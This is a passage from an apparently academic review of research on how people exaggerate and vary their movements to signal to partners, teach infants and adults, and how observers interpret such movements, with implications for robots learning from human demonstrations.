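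More dots naturally suggest more weight, whereas colours have no such order, so Schmitz and colleagues note that the dots are closer to icons than to true symbols. So people stopped signalling through grasp height alone when they had a ready-made scale, but not when they would have had to invent an arbitrary code. The experiment does not establish whether people need marks with a natural link to weight or would accept any ordered set.

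The grasp heights are hard to fit into the 2013 theory of signalling, in which an observer interprets a movement by comparing it with the normal version of each possible action. Here the normal grasp height was the same for every weight. Even when Schmitz and colleagues asked six more people to lift tubes of 70 and 1,510 g alone, they found no difference in height. But of 24 people asked where they would grasp such objects, 18 said they would hold a light one at the top and 19 a heavy one at the bottom. The pairs apparently built their code on this shared idea about lifting, and they learned from the scale whether they had understood each other.

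In the third experiment, two of the six pairs used the opposite code, holding heavy tubes at the top. With those pairs, a robot that always assumed low means heavy would have mistaken every light tube for a heavy one and vice versa. It would have needed the same feedback from the scale that the human partners had.

### Do people signal less when there is less need or more cost?

*Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions* is the most direct test of the cost-benefit account. It used a two-player motor game and varied the penalty for signaling and the receiver's uncertainty. The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, senders move differently depending on where the target is, so the receiver can infer its location. In a pooling equilibrium, senders move the same way wherever the target is, so the receiver learns nothing about its location.

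Suppose a correct guess by the receiver earns the sender one point. A perfectly clear signal is then worth up to half a point per round if the receiver would otherwise be right half the time, but at most a tenth of a point if the receiver would be right nine times out of ten anyway. Players in the experiment showed both kinds of behaviour and shifted between them as predicted. This is better evidence that people weigh a signal's effort against its benefit than the grasping studies offer, because nobody in those studies set or measured the effort of raising the wrist higher. But people may calculate more in a game where the experimenters set the penalty for signalling than they would when carrying a sofa.

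In the balancing task of Schmitz and colleagues, by contrast, people signalled the weight even when their partner already knew it. On half the trials both people learned the weight, and a recorded voice announced beforehand who would receive the information, so the first person to move knew that there was nothing to communicate. In the first experiment, the difference in grasp height between light and medium objects was 1.6 cm smaller on these trials, but the difference between medium and heavy objects did not reliably change. Neither difference changed reliably in the other three experiments. Schmitz and colleagues single out only two of the 48 people who used grasp height when the partner needed it and stopped when the partner did not.

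The researchers had expected people to stop signalling when both partners knew the weight, and afterwards offered several explanations for why they continued. Repeating the signal when both know the weight may confirm what it means, much as pointing to a dog while saying "dog" does. It may also show commitment to the partnership, as nodding along does in a conversation. And because the two kinds of trial were mixed at random, signalling every time may have been easier than switching back and forth.

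The last explanation would partly reconcile these results with the cost-benefit account. Grasping a light tube 7 cm higher takes almost no effort, so a sender saves very little by not signalling, and deciding on each trial whether to signal takes some thought. Under the first explanation, the redundant signal also has a purpose, though its benefit comes on later trials. Neither explanation was tested. A good test would make signalling tiring and keep the informed and uninformed trials in separate blocks.

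A machine should not assume that an exaggerated movement means the person thinks it doesn't know the task. Someone who is used to signalling to a robot may continue long after the robot has learned. This does little harm to a pragmatic learner, because the signals are still true. It is more of a problem when the person stops signalling, because the learner may then read meaning into movements that no longer have any.

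People seem to keep track of how well a partner is following. Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) had pairs grasp a bottle-shaped object over hundreds of trials. Pezzulo and Vesper explain in their talk that the leader's movements came in sets of three that followed a rule, such as up-down-up or down-down-down. The follower could not predict the first two movements, but could predict the third after working out the rules.

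Candidi and colleagues then compared six explanations of how much the leader signalled on each trial. The first was that nothing specific affected it. Three used the pair's past timing errors, taken from the previous trial, several recent trials or the whole session. The fifth used errors on the third movement of each set, which show whether the follower has learned the rules, and the sixth used what the follower's hand was doing at that moment. They scored each explanation on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. Leaders relied on past interactions, while followers' copying depended more on what the leader was doing at that moment. How leaders signalled also predicted how well the pair did later, especially when the signalling depended on the third-movement errors.

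Candidi and colleagues conclude that the leader's strategy improves later performance. That is plausible, but they did not assign strategies to leaders, and attentive people may both signal and coordinate well. The finding that leaders adjust to a partner's earlier errors is firmer, and it conflicts with a common simplification in inverse reinforcement learning. Multiplying the probabilities of separate demonstrations treats each one as independent of how the learner did on the one before. If people adjust to a partner's errors, a teacher may make a later demonstration less exaggerated because they believe the learner has learned the lesson.

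### Signal or side effect?

Most of these experiments create good conditions for signalling. Sacheli and colleagues acknowledge that giving only one partner the information may have encouraged people to signal. Their study and the one by Schmitz and colleagues also forbade speech, and the task gave people a reason to coordinate well. The results show that people can signal through movement, and often do when they have no other way to communicate. They are much weaker evidence of how often people signal when they can talk, as in a kitchen where one person could say "the heavy one".

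Roles are less fixed outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions*, recorded eye and hand movements in a continuous game in which people alternated between leading and following. They found marked differences between the roles, but point out that followers usually have fewer options in ordinary life too. When two people load a bike onto a car rack, the second has to take whichever end the first leaves free. Some differences between leaders and followers may therefore come from the choices open to them rather than from signalling.

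The tasks also offer only a few alternatives, such as two grips or three weights, so they provide little evidence about which contrast a sender would exaggerate if there were 20 objects on a table.

The samples are too small to give a good estimate of how common any particular signal is. Schmitz and colleagues chose six pairs per experiment because they expected large effects, since a signal has to be obvious to work. That number is reasonable for finding out whether signals appear at all. But if three of six pairs use grasp height, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 12 to 88 per cent, which is too wide to be much use to a designer who wants to know how many people signal that way.

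Deliberate signals are also hard to tell apart from side effects of coordinating. The best evidence that people signal deliberately comes from the weight experiments, where nearly all participants could explain their code afterwards and people working alone did nothing similar. Sacheli and colleagues also say that leading involves intentional communication, but they infer this from the movements and from the fact that the leader knows more than the follower.

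*Sequential aiming in pairs* compares two versions of a task. In one, a person aims at a first target and a partner continues to a second. In the other, one person does the whole sequence, using a different hand for each half. The solo version serves as a control because people don't need to signal to their own other hand. If the first movement changes in the same way in both versions, the change probably comes from planning the sequence, and a machine should not read it as a message.

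## How people change their movements when they teach

A partner in a joint action has to respond within moments, while a learner usually has more time but has to work out what an action is for and how to repeat it. A teacher may therefore need to emphasise different things. Most of the evidence on this comes from parents showing objects to infants. These parents exaggerate, repeat and segment their movements, a style psychologists call "motionese".

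Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn introduced the term "motionese" in 2002, after filming mothers showing unusual objects to their own infant or to an adult they knew. Raters scored each recording on eight scales. *Motion tracking of parents' infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions* (van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) recounts that mothers scored higher with infants on six of them: closeness to the partner, range of motion, repetition, simplicity, enthusiasm and interactiveness. The raters saw no difference in speed, but a replication ten years later, which included fathers, found that parents moved more slowly for infants. Ratings of whole sessions cannot settle this disagreement, because a parent may slow down for one action and speed up for another.

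### Changes that depend on the action

Van Schaik and colleagues tracked the index fingers of parents as they demonstrated four cylinders that looked alike except for colour. Shaking the grey one made it rattle, twisting the orange one made a different sound, pressing the red one turned on a light, and the yellow one pulled apart into halves. Forty parents of 14-month-olds took part, and 31 provided complete movement data. Each parent demonstrated the objects to one adult, then to their infant, then to another adult. One adult was the experimenter, who knew the objects, and the other pretended never to have seen them. Parents believed the study was about how infants and adults learn, so they had little reason to pay attention to their own movements.

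| Action and effect | Length of the movement for infants | Speed for infants | Average number of demonstrations to infants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shake, rattle | Longer | Slower | 2.2 |
| Twist, sound | No reliable difference | Slower | 4.1 |
| Press, light | Longer* | Faster* | 5.6 |
| Pull, two halves | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 1.8 |

(*Only in comparison with the adult who knew the object.)

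Some changes were common to all four objects. Parents held every object closer to the infant than to either adult, which was by far the most consistent difference. They also displayed the effects to infants for longer, although for the light this was again true only in comparison with the knowledgeable adult. Parents repeated demonstrations for infants but rarely gave adults more than one.

Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that parents slow down when the movement itself produces the effect, as in twisting, because the infant has to see exactly how the hand moves. The finger's path to a button matters less, so parents can make that part large and quick to attract attention. The results fit this explanation, but each object combined a different movement with a different effect, so four objects are too few to test it.

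A machine that treats these demonstrations as ordinary goal-seeking would make two mistakes. It would infer from the finger resting on the button that the parent likes the light to be on. And if it counted every demonstration as separate evidence, it would have about three times as much evidence for pressing as for pulling, though parents more likely repeated the press because infants found the button harder.

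Parents did not reliably change their movements depending on whether the adult they were teaching seemed new to the objects or already knew them. A partner's ignorance was therefore not enough to produce motionese. Both adults already knew how to twist and press things, and only had to learn which colour went with which action. An experiment by Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2009) also suggests that the learner's presumed ability matters. Adults indicating a location on a virtual game board signalled more strongly when they believed their partner was a child, although the partner was really an adult. How people demonstrate something to a robot may likewise depend on how capable they think it is.

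Parents keep some of these habits as their children grow. Rohlfing, Vollmer and colleagues (2022), in *Which “motionese” parameters change with children’s age*, filmed parents stacking cups, placing blocks on poles and putting rings in a box for children aged 8 to 30 months. At every age, parents moved about a third more slowly for the child than for another adult, and they paused for 16 to 20 per cent of the action, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for the adult. With the youngest children, parents more often took long paths for the distance covered and made straight movements with stops at the corners. Rohlfing and colleagues conclude that slowness and pauses mark the steps of a task, and that the features that fade with age attract attention.

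The second half of that conclusion is less well supported. How parents adapted to the child differed reliably between age groups only in the straightness of their movements. Parents also always demonstrated to the child before the adult, so practice may explain some of their extra speed with adults. Van Schaik and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the infant's session in the middle.

### Does motionese help infants learn?

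In van Schaik and colleagues' experiment, neither larger nor slower movements reliably preceded infants' successful attempts. Parents' hands were on average about 6 cm further from the infant before a success than before a failure, even though parents generally came closer to infants than to adults. Infants may not be able to see all of a large movement close up, and parents who held the rattle further away did shake it over longer distances (a correlation of −0.42 between closeness and distance covered). Distance may also stop the infant from grabbing the object. Both explanations came after the results, and parents were not assigned to stand near or far.

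Experiments in which adults perform motionese on instruction have found clearer benefits. In one, by Williamson and Brand (2014), two-year-olds imitated more actions after an exaggerated demonstration than after an ordinary one. But Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) point out in *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* that such experiments changed the size of the movements together with other features, such as repetition or emotional engagement, so they do not isolate the effect of size.

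Speech also contributes to teaching. Schreiner, van Schaik and colleagues, in *Let's talk action* (2020), observed 35 mothers demonstrating four new objects to their 14-month-olds. The mothers spent most of the time either talking or demonstrating, and rarely did both at once. How they spoke predicted whether the infants learned the actions, even after accounting for how they moved. A learner given only the recorded movements would miss what the speech contributes.

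### Variation that holds attention

Teachers can also vary a movement from one repetition to the next. Fukuyama and colleagues (2015) tracked mothers showing 11- to 13-month-olds how to nest cups. The distance a mother moved the cup varied more when her infant had just done something irrelevant, such as banging the cups, and less when the infant had just nested one. Mothers of 6- to 8-month-olds, who do not yet have the motor skill for the task, did not show this pattern.

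The mothers may have been trying to regain the infant's attention, or may just have become less orderly when the game went badly. To find out whether variation attracts attention, Meyer and colleagues controlled the variation. They showed 15-month-olds an animated figure putting rings on a peg, stacking cups and dropping balls into a bucket. For each infant, one action was always performed at a normal height, one was always exaggerated, and one varied between the two. The infants saw 20 movements of each kind while electrodes recorded their brain activity.

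Meyer and colleagues measured infants' attention by theta power, the strength of a slow brain rhythm of 4 to 5 cycles per second over the front of the head. Theta power was highest for the mixed movements (10.4), compared with 8.5 for the normal ones and 7.8 for the constantly exaggerated ones. The difference was reliable at only one of the three electrodes the researchers had chosen in advance, and only 23 of the 47 infants tested provided usable data. Still, constant exaggeration did not raise theta power, which counts against the idea that large movements hold attention just because they are large.

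Meyer and colleagues then asked whether the infants were responding to surprise. They assumed that an infant keeps count of the movements so far, and measured the surprise of each new one in bits:

surprise = −log₂ [(earlier movements of this kind + 1) / (all earlier movements + 2)]

After five normal movements, another normal one has a probability of 6/7 and a surprise of 0.22 bits, while an exaggerated one has a probability of 1/7 and a surprise of 2.8 bits. After five exaggerated movements, a normal one would be the surprising one. This measure of surprise predicted theta power slightly better than a measure of the sequence's complexity. Meyer and colleagues did this analysis after finding the main result, so it needs repeating on new data.

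The link to learning is weaker. Infants with higher theta power during the mixed movements were more likely to perform that action later when they had only the right objects in front of them (a correlation of about 0.5), but the link was not reliable when other objects were also available. As a group, the infants did no better after mixed movements than after constantly exaggerated ones:

| Infants who performed the action at least once | Normal | Exaggerated | Mixed |
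| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With other objects available (23 infants) | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| With only the right objects (22 infants) | 9 | 12 | 12 |

Both kinds of exaggeration may therefore help, but these numbers are not evidence that variation teaches better than size. Infants with higher theta power were also more likely to reach first for an object that did not belong to the demonstrated action. Meyer and colleagues take this to mean that the infants had finished learning and wanted something new, but it could equally mean that they had failed to learn.

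### Teaching and synchronising compared directly

Studies of motionese and studies of joint action differ in the partner's age, the task and the measurements, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of teaching. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018) kept the task the same and studied only adults. The full account is in McEllin's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*.

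Pairs of people without musical training played a ten-key xylophone projected onto a table, using a drumstick with a motion sensor in its head. The informed person in each pair memorised a four-note melody and played it alone while the partner faced the wall. What the pair did next differed across three experiments, each with 12 pairs analysed. In the first, the informed person played the melody for the partner, who then tried to reproduce it. In the second, the two played at the same time, although the partner did not know the melody. In the third, they played at the same time after both had learned it. Pairs could not talk about the task in any of the experiments.

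The table shows how the informed person's strokes differed from those they made when playing alone. The numbers are partial eta squared, the share of variation explained by the change from playing alone, after excluding variation explained by other factors. By convention, 0.14 or more counts as large.

| | Teaching | Synchronising, partner does not know the melody | Synchronising, partner knows it |
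| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height of the stroke | Higher (0.54) | Higher (0.36) | Higher (0.80) |
| Speed on the way up | No reliable change (0.17) | Slower (0.73) | No reliable change (0.02) |
| Speed on the way down | No reliable change (0.29) | Slower (0.84) | Slower (0.85) |

People raised the drumstick higher in all three experiments, and by about as much when teaching as when synchronising with an uninformed partner. They slowed down reliably only when synchronising. McEllin suggests that a slow upward movement helps a partner see where the next note is, because people slowed this movement only for partners who did not know the melody. A slow downward movement would help the partner judge when the stick will land, which even an informed partner has to predict.

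With 12 teachers, a moderate change in speed could easily go undetected, and the change on the way down was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). McEllin therefore urges caution about speed in teaching. There is stronger evidence that having a partner affected speed differently in the teaching experiment than in the first synchronising experiment, both on the way up (p = 0.01) and on the way down (p = 0.03). So adults in this task slowed down more to synchronise than to teach, but they may also slow down somewhat to teach.

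The cause of the slowing is harder to establish. Someone who has to land at the same moment as a less certain partner may slow down only to wait for them. The cause of the higher strokes is also uncertain, because in every experiment the partner could see and hear the joint performance but not the solo one, and people may play more expansively for any audience. It is unclear whether the higher strokes helped the students learn. Their error rate fell from 11 to 8 per cent over the three rounds, but this could be due to chance, and McEllin did not design the experiments to test learning.

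Slowness is also an unreliable sign of coordination in other tasks. Rohlfing and colleagues found that parents slowed down for children who only had to watch, and van Schaik and colleagues found the same for shaking and twisting. A teacher demonstrating four strokes on identical keys has little to explain about *how* to move, and so has less reason to slow down than a parent demonstrating a twist.

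### Predictability and surprise

Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues try to bring the two lines of research together in their review, *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning* (2026). They propose that people adjust how predictable or surprising their movements are both when coordinating and when teaching, but for different purposes. They define surprise as the gap between what an observer expects and what the observer sees.

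In coordination, an exaggerated path is surprising at first, but the sender repeats it with little variation, so the partner comes to expect it. In teaching, surprise directs the learner to the informative part of an action, and more regular movements may then help the learner pick out the pattern. Coordination therefore favours low variability, while teaching can favour high variability. (The review gives van Schaik and colleagues' speeds the wrong way round. Parents shook the rattle more slowly for infants and reached for the light faster.)

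The evidence that teachers' movements are highly variable is weaker than this contrast implies. Meyer and colleagues produced the variation themselves, so their experiment tests how infants respond to it, not whether teachers produce it. Fukuyama and colleagues did measure teachers, but found that variation fell once the infant succeeded. This supports the idea that teachers adapt to the learner and only sometimes move more variably than coordinating partners.

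The common scale also needs a reference point, because an exaggerated lift can be surprising compared with how people normally lift things but entirely predictable compared with the last ten lifts. Unless the framework specifies which expectation to use, it could fit almost any pattern of movement.

Sacheli and colleagues make testable predictions. An adult should move more predictably when coordinating with an infant requires precise timing, and should make more surprising movements when the infant has to work out which of several objects the adult is going for. Both changes should shrink once the routine is familiar. If infants notice the changes, they should predict the adult's actions better and coordinate more smoothly. The researchers acknowledge that no study has yet directly examined whether adults change their movements to coordinate with infants, so the parallel with signalling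 between adults remains a hypothesis.

### The same exaggeration with two meanings

An unusually high movement can mean "this is my target" or "attend to this part", and an observer who doesn't know the person's purpose may mistake one for the other. Suppose a robot sees somebody lift a cup in a high arc and has to infer whether it will go on the upper or the lower shelf, when both are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that people who are coordinating make a high arc 80 per cent of the time for the upper shelf and 20 per cent for the lower one, while people who are teaching how to carry a full cup make one 60 per cent of the time for either shelf.

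| What the robot assumes about the person | Belief in the upper shelf after a high arc |
| --- | --- |
| Coordinating | 0.80 |
| Teaching | 0.50 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.64 |

The arc alone raises the probability that someone is teaching rather than coordinating only from 0.50 to 0.55. Observers can use speed as well as height to tell the two apart, at least in the xylophone task. Variation across repetitions might also help, but a teacher whose pupil is doing well may come to move as regularly as someone who is coordinating.

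A robot can often infer the purpose of an exaggerated movement better from the situation than from the movement itself. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* distinguishes movements that inform an observer, as in teaching, from those that help two people act together in real time, and a robot can usually determine whether it has to act while the person is moving. If it only has to watch, an exaggerated movement is more likely to mark something worth learning. This doesn't work for a robot that passes ingredients to a cook while learning the recipe, because the cook may exaggerate one movement to show where to put the bowl and the next to show how to fold in the eggs.

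## Experiments on what observers read from movement

A cook who exaggerates a movement to inform a helper succeeds only if the helper notices it and understands what it means. To test what people understand from movement, psychologists show them short clips and ask what the person in the clip is about to do, or whether that person is trying to communicate. Most of these tasks offer two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time.

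### What is the person about to do?

People reach for an object slightly differently depending on what they plan to do with it. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, measured this difference and tested whether observers could see it. They tracked the hands of 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. A statistical classifier used 16 measurements, such as wrist height, at ten points during the reach. It correctly identified the purpose of 92 per cent of the movements it had not been trained on.

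Observers watched clips of the same reaches, cut off as the fingers touched the bottle, and did much worse. Cavallo and colleagues scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), which reflects their confidence as well as whether they were right. The AUC is the percentage chance that an observer's answers rate a random pouring clip as more likely to show pouring than a random drinking clip, so guessing scores 50 and perfect answers score 100. On the 100 most typical clips, 18 observers scored 61. Another 17 scored 53 on 256 clips that included less typical reaches, which is close enough to 50 to be luck. The movements contained plenty of information about their purpose, but observers used very little of it.

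Their answers did depend on a few features, above all wrist height about 70 per cent of the way through the reach. A low wrist suggested pouring. Cavallo and colleagues built a model of these judgements and used it to pick the 100 reaches that people should find easiest from a set nobody had yet judged. New observers got 68 per cent of these right. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018) reports accuracy of 74 per cent for drinking and 73 per cent for pouring, again in line with a model's predictions. People can therefore predict an action from kinematics. But Cavallo and colleagues chose their 100 reaches for being easy to read, so the score of 53 per cent is a better guide to how well people read an ordinary grasp.

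*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used more natural scenes and also found little evidence that observers can read intentions from movement. The researchers filmed four actors from across a table as they reached for different cups, either to drink or to move the cup away. A hat hid the actors' eyes. The paper also discusses a 2013 experiment in which people reached for an object either to eat it or to put it somewhere. The two reaches differed measurably, but observers could not tell from the reach which action would follow.

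*Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions* (Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese, 2025) compared reaching for a wooden block to pass it to a partner with reaching for it to place it on a base. One group of 40 observers saw only the actor's arm, and another 40 also saw the face. Both groups scored slightly but reliably above chance. However, the actors in the passing clips had a partner with them, while those in the placing clips were alone. People moved more slowly with a partner present, whatever they planned to do, so the scores may partly reflect the partner's presence rather than the actor's intention.

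| Experiment | Clips | Score (chance is 50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cavallo and colleagues, first | 100 most typical | AUC 61 |
| Cavallo and colleagues, second | 256, typical or not | AUC 53 |
| Cavallo and colleagues, third | 100 predicted to be easiest | 68% correct |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, first (30 people) | 64, with varied actors and cups | 51% correct (median) |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, second (49 people) | The same 64 | 47% correct (mean) |
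| Arcuri and colleagues, arm only | 96 most typical | AUC 54 |
| Arcuri and colleagues, arm and face | The same 96 | AUC 54 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of clips. Cavallo and colleagues showed one kind of bottle close up from the side, so observers had many chances to learn how reaches towards it vary. Rutkowska and colleagues kept changing the actor and the cup, so a high wrist might only reflect the height of the cup. *Doing It Your Way* (2016) also reports that intentions are harder to read in some people's movements than in others'. Some researchers use clips in which the actor's purpose almost determines the grip. In the clips for *Age-related differences in the weighting of kinematic and contextual information* (2025), an actor who wants to eat a doughnut takes it with the whole hand, while one who wants to move it takes its plate with the fingertips. Success with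 such clips is weak evidence that observers can read subtle differences.

Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements in their clips, so it is unclear whether the information was missing or observers failed to use it. In their second result, the average score of 46.9 per cent is about three standard errors below chance, which guessing would rarely produce, though they tested only for scores above chance. The low average suggests that observers saw some difference but took it to mean the opposite. Arcuri and colleagues found seven people who did this among the 40 who saw only the arm. These seven scored under 45, while 20 of the 40 scored 55 or more. The seven tended to take fast movements with a wide grip as a sign of passing, although the passing movements were slower.

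People may have to learn what differences in movement mean. Melzel, Altvater-Mackensen and colleagues (2025), in *The development of children's and adults' use of kinematic cues*, showed children and adults a hand reaching for a near or a far object. Only adults used the hand's kinematics to look at the right object before the hand got there. Ten-year-olds could still say which object the hand would take, and four-year-olds learned to do so during the experiment. Expertise also helps. McEllin describes research in which expert basketball players, but not novices, could tell real passes from fake ones even when they saw only moving points of light.

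A robot that measures a hand precisely might do better than any of these observers. Suppose there is no glass in sight, so only 10 per cent of reaches for the bottle are for pouring. If an observer who is right 68 per cent of the time judges from the movement that a reach is for pouring, the probability rises only to 19 per cent. If a machine that is right 92 per cent of the time makes the same judgement, it rises to 56 per cent. So people have good reason to rely mainly on the situation, and to exaggerate when they need a human partner to understand them. A machine as accurate as the classifier would need less exaggeration, although the classifier only had to distinguish two actions with one bottle.

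### Is the movement a signal, and what is it for?

Nobody in those clips was trying to inform an observer. To test whether people recognise signals, McEllin, Sebanz and Knoblich (2018) made animations of xylophone playing in which a green dot stood for the head of the drumstick. They started from the average movements of people who had played alone, then made the strokes 25 per cent higher or lower, or the playing 25 per cent slower or faster. In later experiments, the playing took up to twice as long, or the upward or downward part of each stroke took up more of the stroke's time. Seven groups of 20 people chose between two descriptions of each animation. The table shows which description each change made more likely.

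| Choice | Higher strokes | Slower playing | Longer way up or down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing alone or synchronising | Synchronising | Synchronising* | Synchronising |
| Playing alone or teaching | Teaching | Teaching | No general effect |
| Synchronising or teaching | Synchronising (weakly) | No reliable effect | Synchronising |

(*Only in the experiment where playing could take up to twice as long.)

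Observers took exaggeration as a sign that the player was informing somebody, and they had some idea whether the purpose was teaching or synchronising. They may get practice from gestures, since people also exaggerate the size and speed of gestures to stress what is relevant, as McEllin notes, citing Trujillo and colleagues (2018). But observers' interpretations only partly matched how players had moved in the earlier xylophone experiments. Observers used height to tell teaching from synchronising, although it had barely distinguished the two in those experiments. They made no reliable use of overall slowness, which had been the better clue.

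All the animations came from solo playing, so no answer was right or wrong and there was no accuracy to compare with chance. McEllin suggests repeating the experiments with real movements from teaching and coordination.

People who know that a movement is a signal may still disagree about what it means. In a 2023 study, Dockendorff and colleagues told 50 people that they would see movements somebody had made to help others guess a target. Observers watched a box slide along a line at various speeds and had to say whether it was going to a near or a far target, both out of view. When the box slid all the way to the target, they strongly tended to read a fast movement as "far", which fits how people naturally move faster towards farther targets. In another version, the box always stopped halfway, vanished and reappeared at the target. Individual observers still matched speeds to targets fairly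 consistently, but about half of them took fast to mean "near". Another 49 people could tell the fast movements from the slow ones, so the disagreement didn't come from failing to see the difference in speed.

If all observers match speed to target consistently but half of them use the reverse code, the group is right 50 per cent of the time, the same as if they had guessed. In a third experiment, people who had first watched the easier version, in which the box slid all the way, were more likely to read fast as "far" when it stopped halfway, at least if the speeds were exaggerated. One group without this experience also preferred "far", so the preference probably varies from sample to sample. A robot that watches somebody signal a later step should therefore learn that person's code, if possible from a case where the target is obvious.

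### Wasted effort and rare movements

Observers may recognise a signal by noticing wasted effort. People expect each other to act efficiently, so a movement that takes more effort than its apparent goal requires suggests another goal. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (2023) gives two reasons why inefficient movements make good signals. They attract attention because they are unexpected, and they look intentional because adults who see a movement achieve nothing tend to assume the movement itself was the goal. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (2025) contrasts such signals with ordinary speech, in which speakers usually keep their wording predictable.

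Inefficient movement alone is a poor sign that someone is signalling, because people also move around obstacles the observer cannot see, and some people are clumsy. Suppose a robot watches someone reach for a cup in a high arc, and one person in five is signalling. With nothing in the way, people who are signalling make a high arc 60 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for others. With an obstacle in the way, everyone makes a high arc.

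| What the robot takes into account | Belief in a signal after one high arc | After a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the wasted effort | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| A one-in-ten chance of an obstacle out of view | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| An obstacle in plain view | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No obstacle, but a clumsy person who makes high arcs 30% of the time anyway | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The second arc makes the first robot almost certain, but it gives the second robot no new evidence, because a hidden obstacle would cause the same arc again. Repetition does help rule out clumsiness, because a clumsy person's errors vary. To rule out an obstacle, the robot would have to look behind whatever blocks its view, or check whether the person still makes the arc when nobody needs the information.

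McEllin found a hint that observers allow for clumsiness. When the playing was slow and the stick took very long to come down, people became less likely to answer "teaching". McEllin suggests that they took the delay for hesitation or a mistake, but the result was unexpected and comes from a single experiment.

Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, propose a different rule. They argue that people expect a communicative movement to make clear, quickly, that its purpose is not to change the physical world. The important question is then how rarely anybody would make the movement for a practical purpose, rather than how much effort it wastes. Zigzagging towards a door is wasteful but still gets you to the door, while pacing back and forth along the same line gets you nowhere. In their model, the observer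 calculates

P(practical purpose | movement) ∝ P(practical purpose) × sum over all goals of [P(movement | goal) × P(goal)]

and a movement looks communicative if no practical goal makes it likely.

Royka and colleagues first showed people a moving dot that represented somebody walking, seen from above, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how likely the walker was to be communicating. Ratings rose with the path's departure from the shortest route (a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication) and with the number of repetitions. The same paths scored 4.64 on average in the open but 2.99 when walls explained the detours, so observers were responding to more than the path's shape. But somebody who looks for wasted effort and takes the walls into account would give the same ratings, so this result counts only against a version of the inefficiency account that ignores the walls.

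The paths that the model misjudged are better evidence for the new rule. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.77, but they were based only on the whole path, not on how soon the lack of a goal became clear. People gave higher ratings than the model predicted to paths that retraced themselves, and lower ratings to paths that at first seemed to lead somewhere. Both errors make sense if people care how quickly a movement reveals its purpose. The correlation rose to 0.90 without these two groups of paths, but leaving out the worst-fitting cases tends to improve a correlation. It would be more convincing to revise the model to include how quickly a path reveals its purpose, then test it on new paths.

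Royka and colleagues also filmed a woman making everyday hand movements, such as wiping her hands. In some clips she made the movement in a place where it could serve no purpose, and in others she repeated it three times. Observers had to choose whether the altered movement or the ordinary one was communicative. The table shows how often they chose the altered one; chance is 50 per cent.

| Observers | Displaced movement | Repeated movement |
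| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 84% | 91% |
| San Borja, a town in Bolivia | 61% | 76% |
| Tsimane’, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon | 56% | 63% |

These results were all reliably above chance, so the tendency is not limited to Americans. It was much weaker among the Tsimane’, although Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently. Ratings of how weird the movements looked followed a different pattern, so strangeness does not explain the judgements.

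Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, a conference paper, compare two accounts of how observers recognise mime. In the first, practical and communicative purposes compete, so a movement should look most communicative when no practical purpose can explain it. In the second, recognising the practical action helps observers see the message. Thirty students rated one-second clips of an actress going through motions such as drinking from a mug. Her movements were the same in three settings:

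| Where the object was | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Clips in which observers identified the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table, within reach | 5.29 | 85% |
| Not there | 3.87 | 42% |

Observers rated going through the motions of drinking with no mug in sight as the least communicative, even though it has the least practical purpose and would have rated highest if practical and communicative purposes simply competed. Within the two settings where the object was not in her hand, the actions that observers identified more often also got higher ratings. Wasted effort therefore seems to work best as a signal when the observer can tell what the movement refers to.

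This conflicts less with Royka and colleagues' proposal than it first appears to. Royka and colleagues told observers that the communicative movements were established gestures, so observers could believe a movement had a meaning without guessing what it was. Gong and colleagues did not define "communicative", and some students may have rated how well the actress got her message across. They would then have rated an incomprehensible gesture low even if she was obviously making it for somebody. Royka and colleagues themselves expect that an unfamiliar gesture has to show both that it is a message and what it means.

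Neither account quite fits signalling through useful actions. Someone who lifts a cup unusually high to inform a partner still moves the cup, so under Royka and colleagues' rule the lift should not look especially communicative. They treated practical and communicative purposes as alternatives, though they acknowledge that real actions often have both. A partner can use the lift to predict where the cup is going without noticing that it is a signal. A robot trained to recognise communication from waves and mimes would probably miss most exaggerated lifts. It should not conclude that a person is a literal demonstrator just because nothing they do looks like a gesture.

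### Watching clips and working together

Observers who watch clips of movements often know more about the sender's purpose than a partner would. McEllin told observers that half the animations showed teaching or synchronising, and Dockendorff and colleagues told them that every movement contained a hint. Suppose a robot recognises three quarters of signals but also mistakes a quarter of ordinary movements for signals. If half of all movements are signals, three quarters of the movements it picks out are real signals. If only one in 20 is a signal, which may be closer to the truth in a kitchen, about one in seven of the movements it picks out is a real signal.

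Arcuri and colleagues showed observers some reaches directed at them and others directed away. Observers were no more accurate when the reach came towards them, and in the first experiment they recognised passing faster when it was directed at somebody else. Even when a reach is filmed from the partner's seat, the observer only watches it, while a real partner also has to choose an action and time it. For this reason, *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* argues that research on simple information exchange may not be enough to explain coordination.

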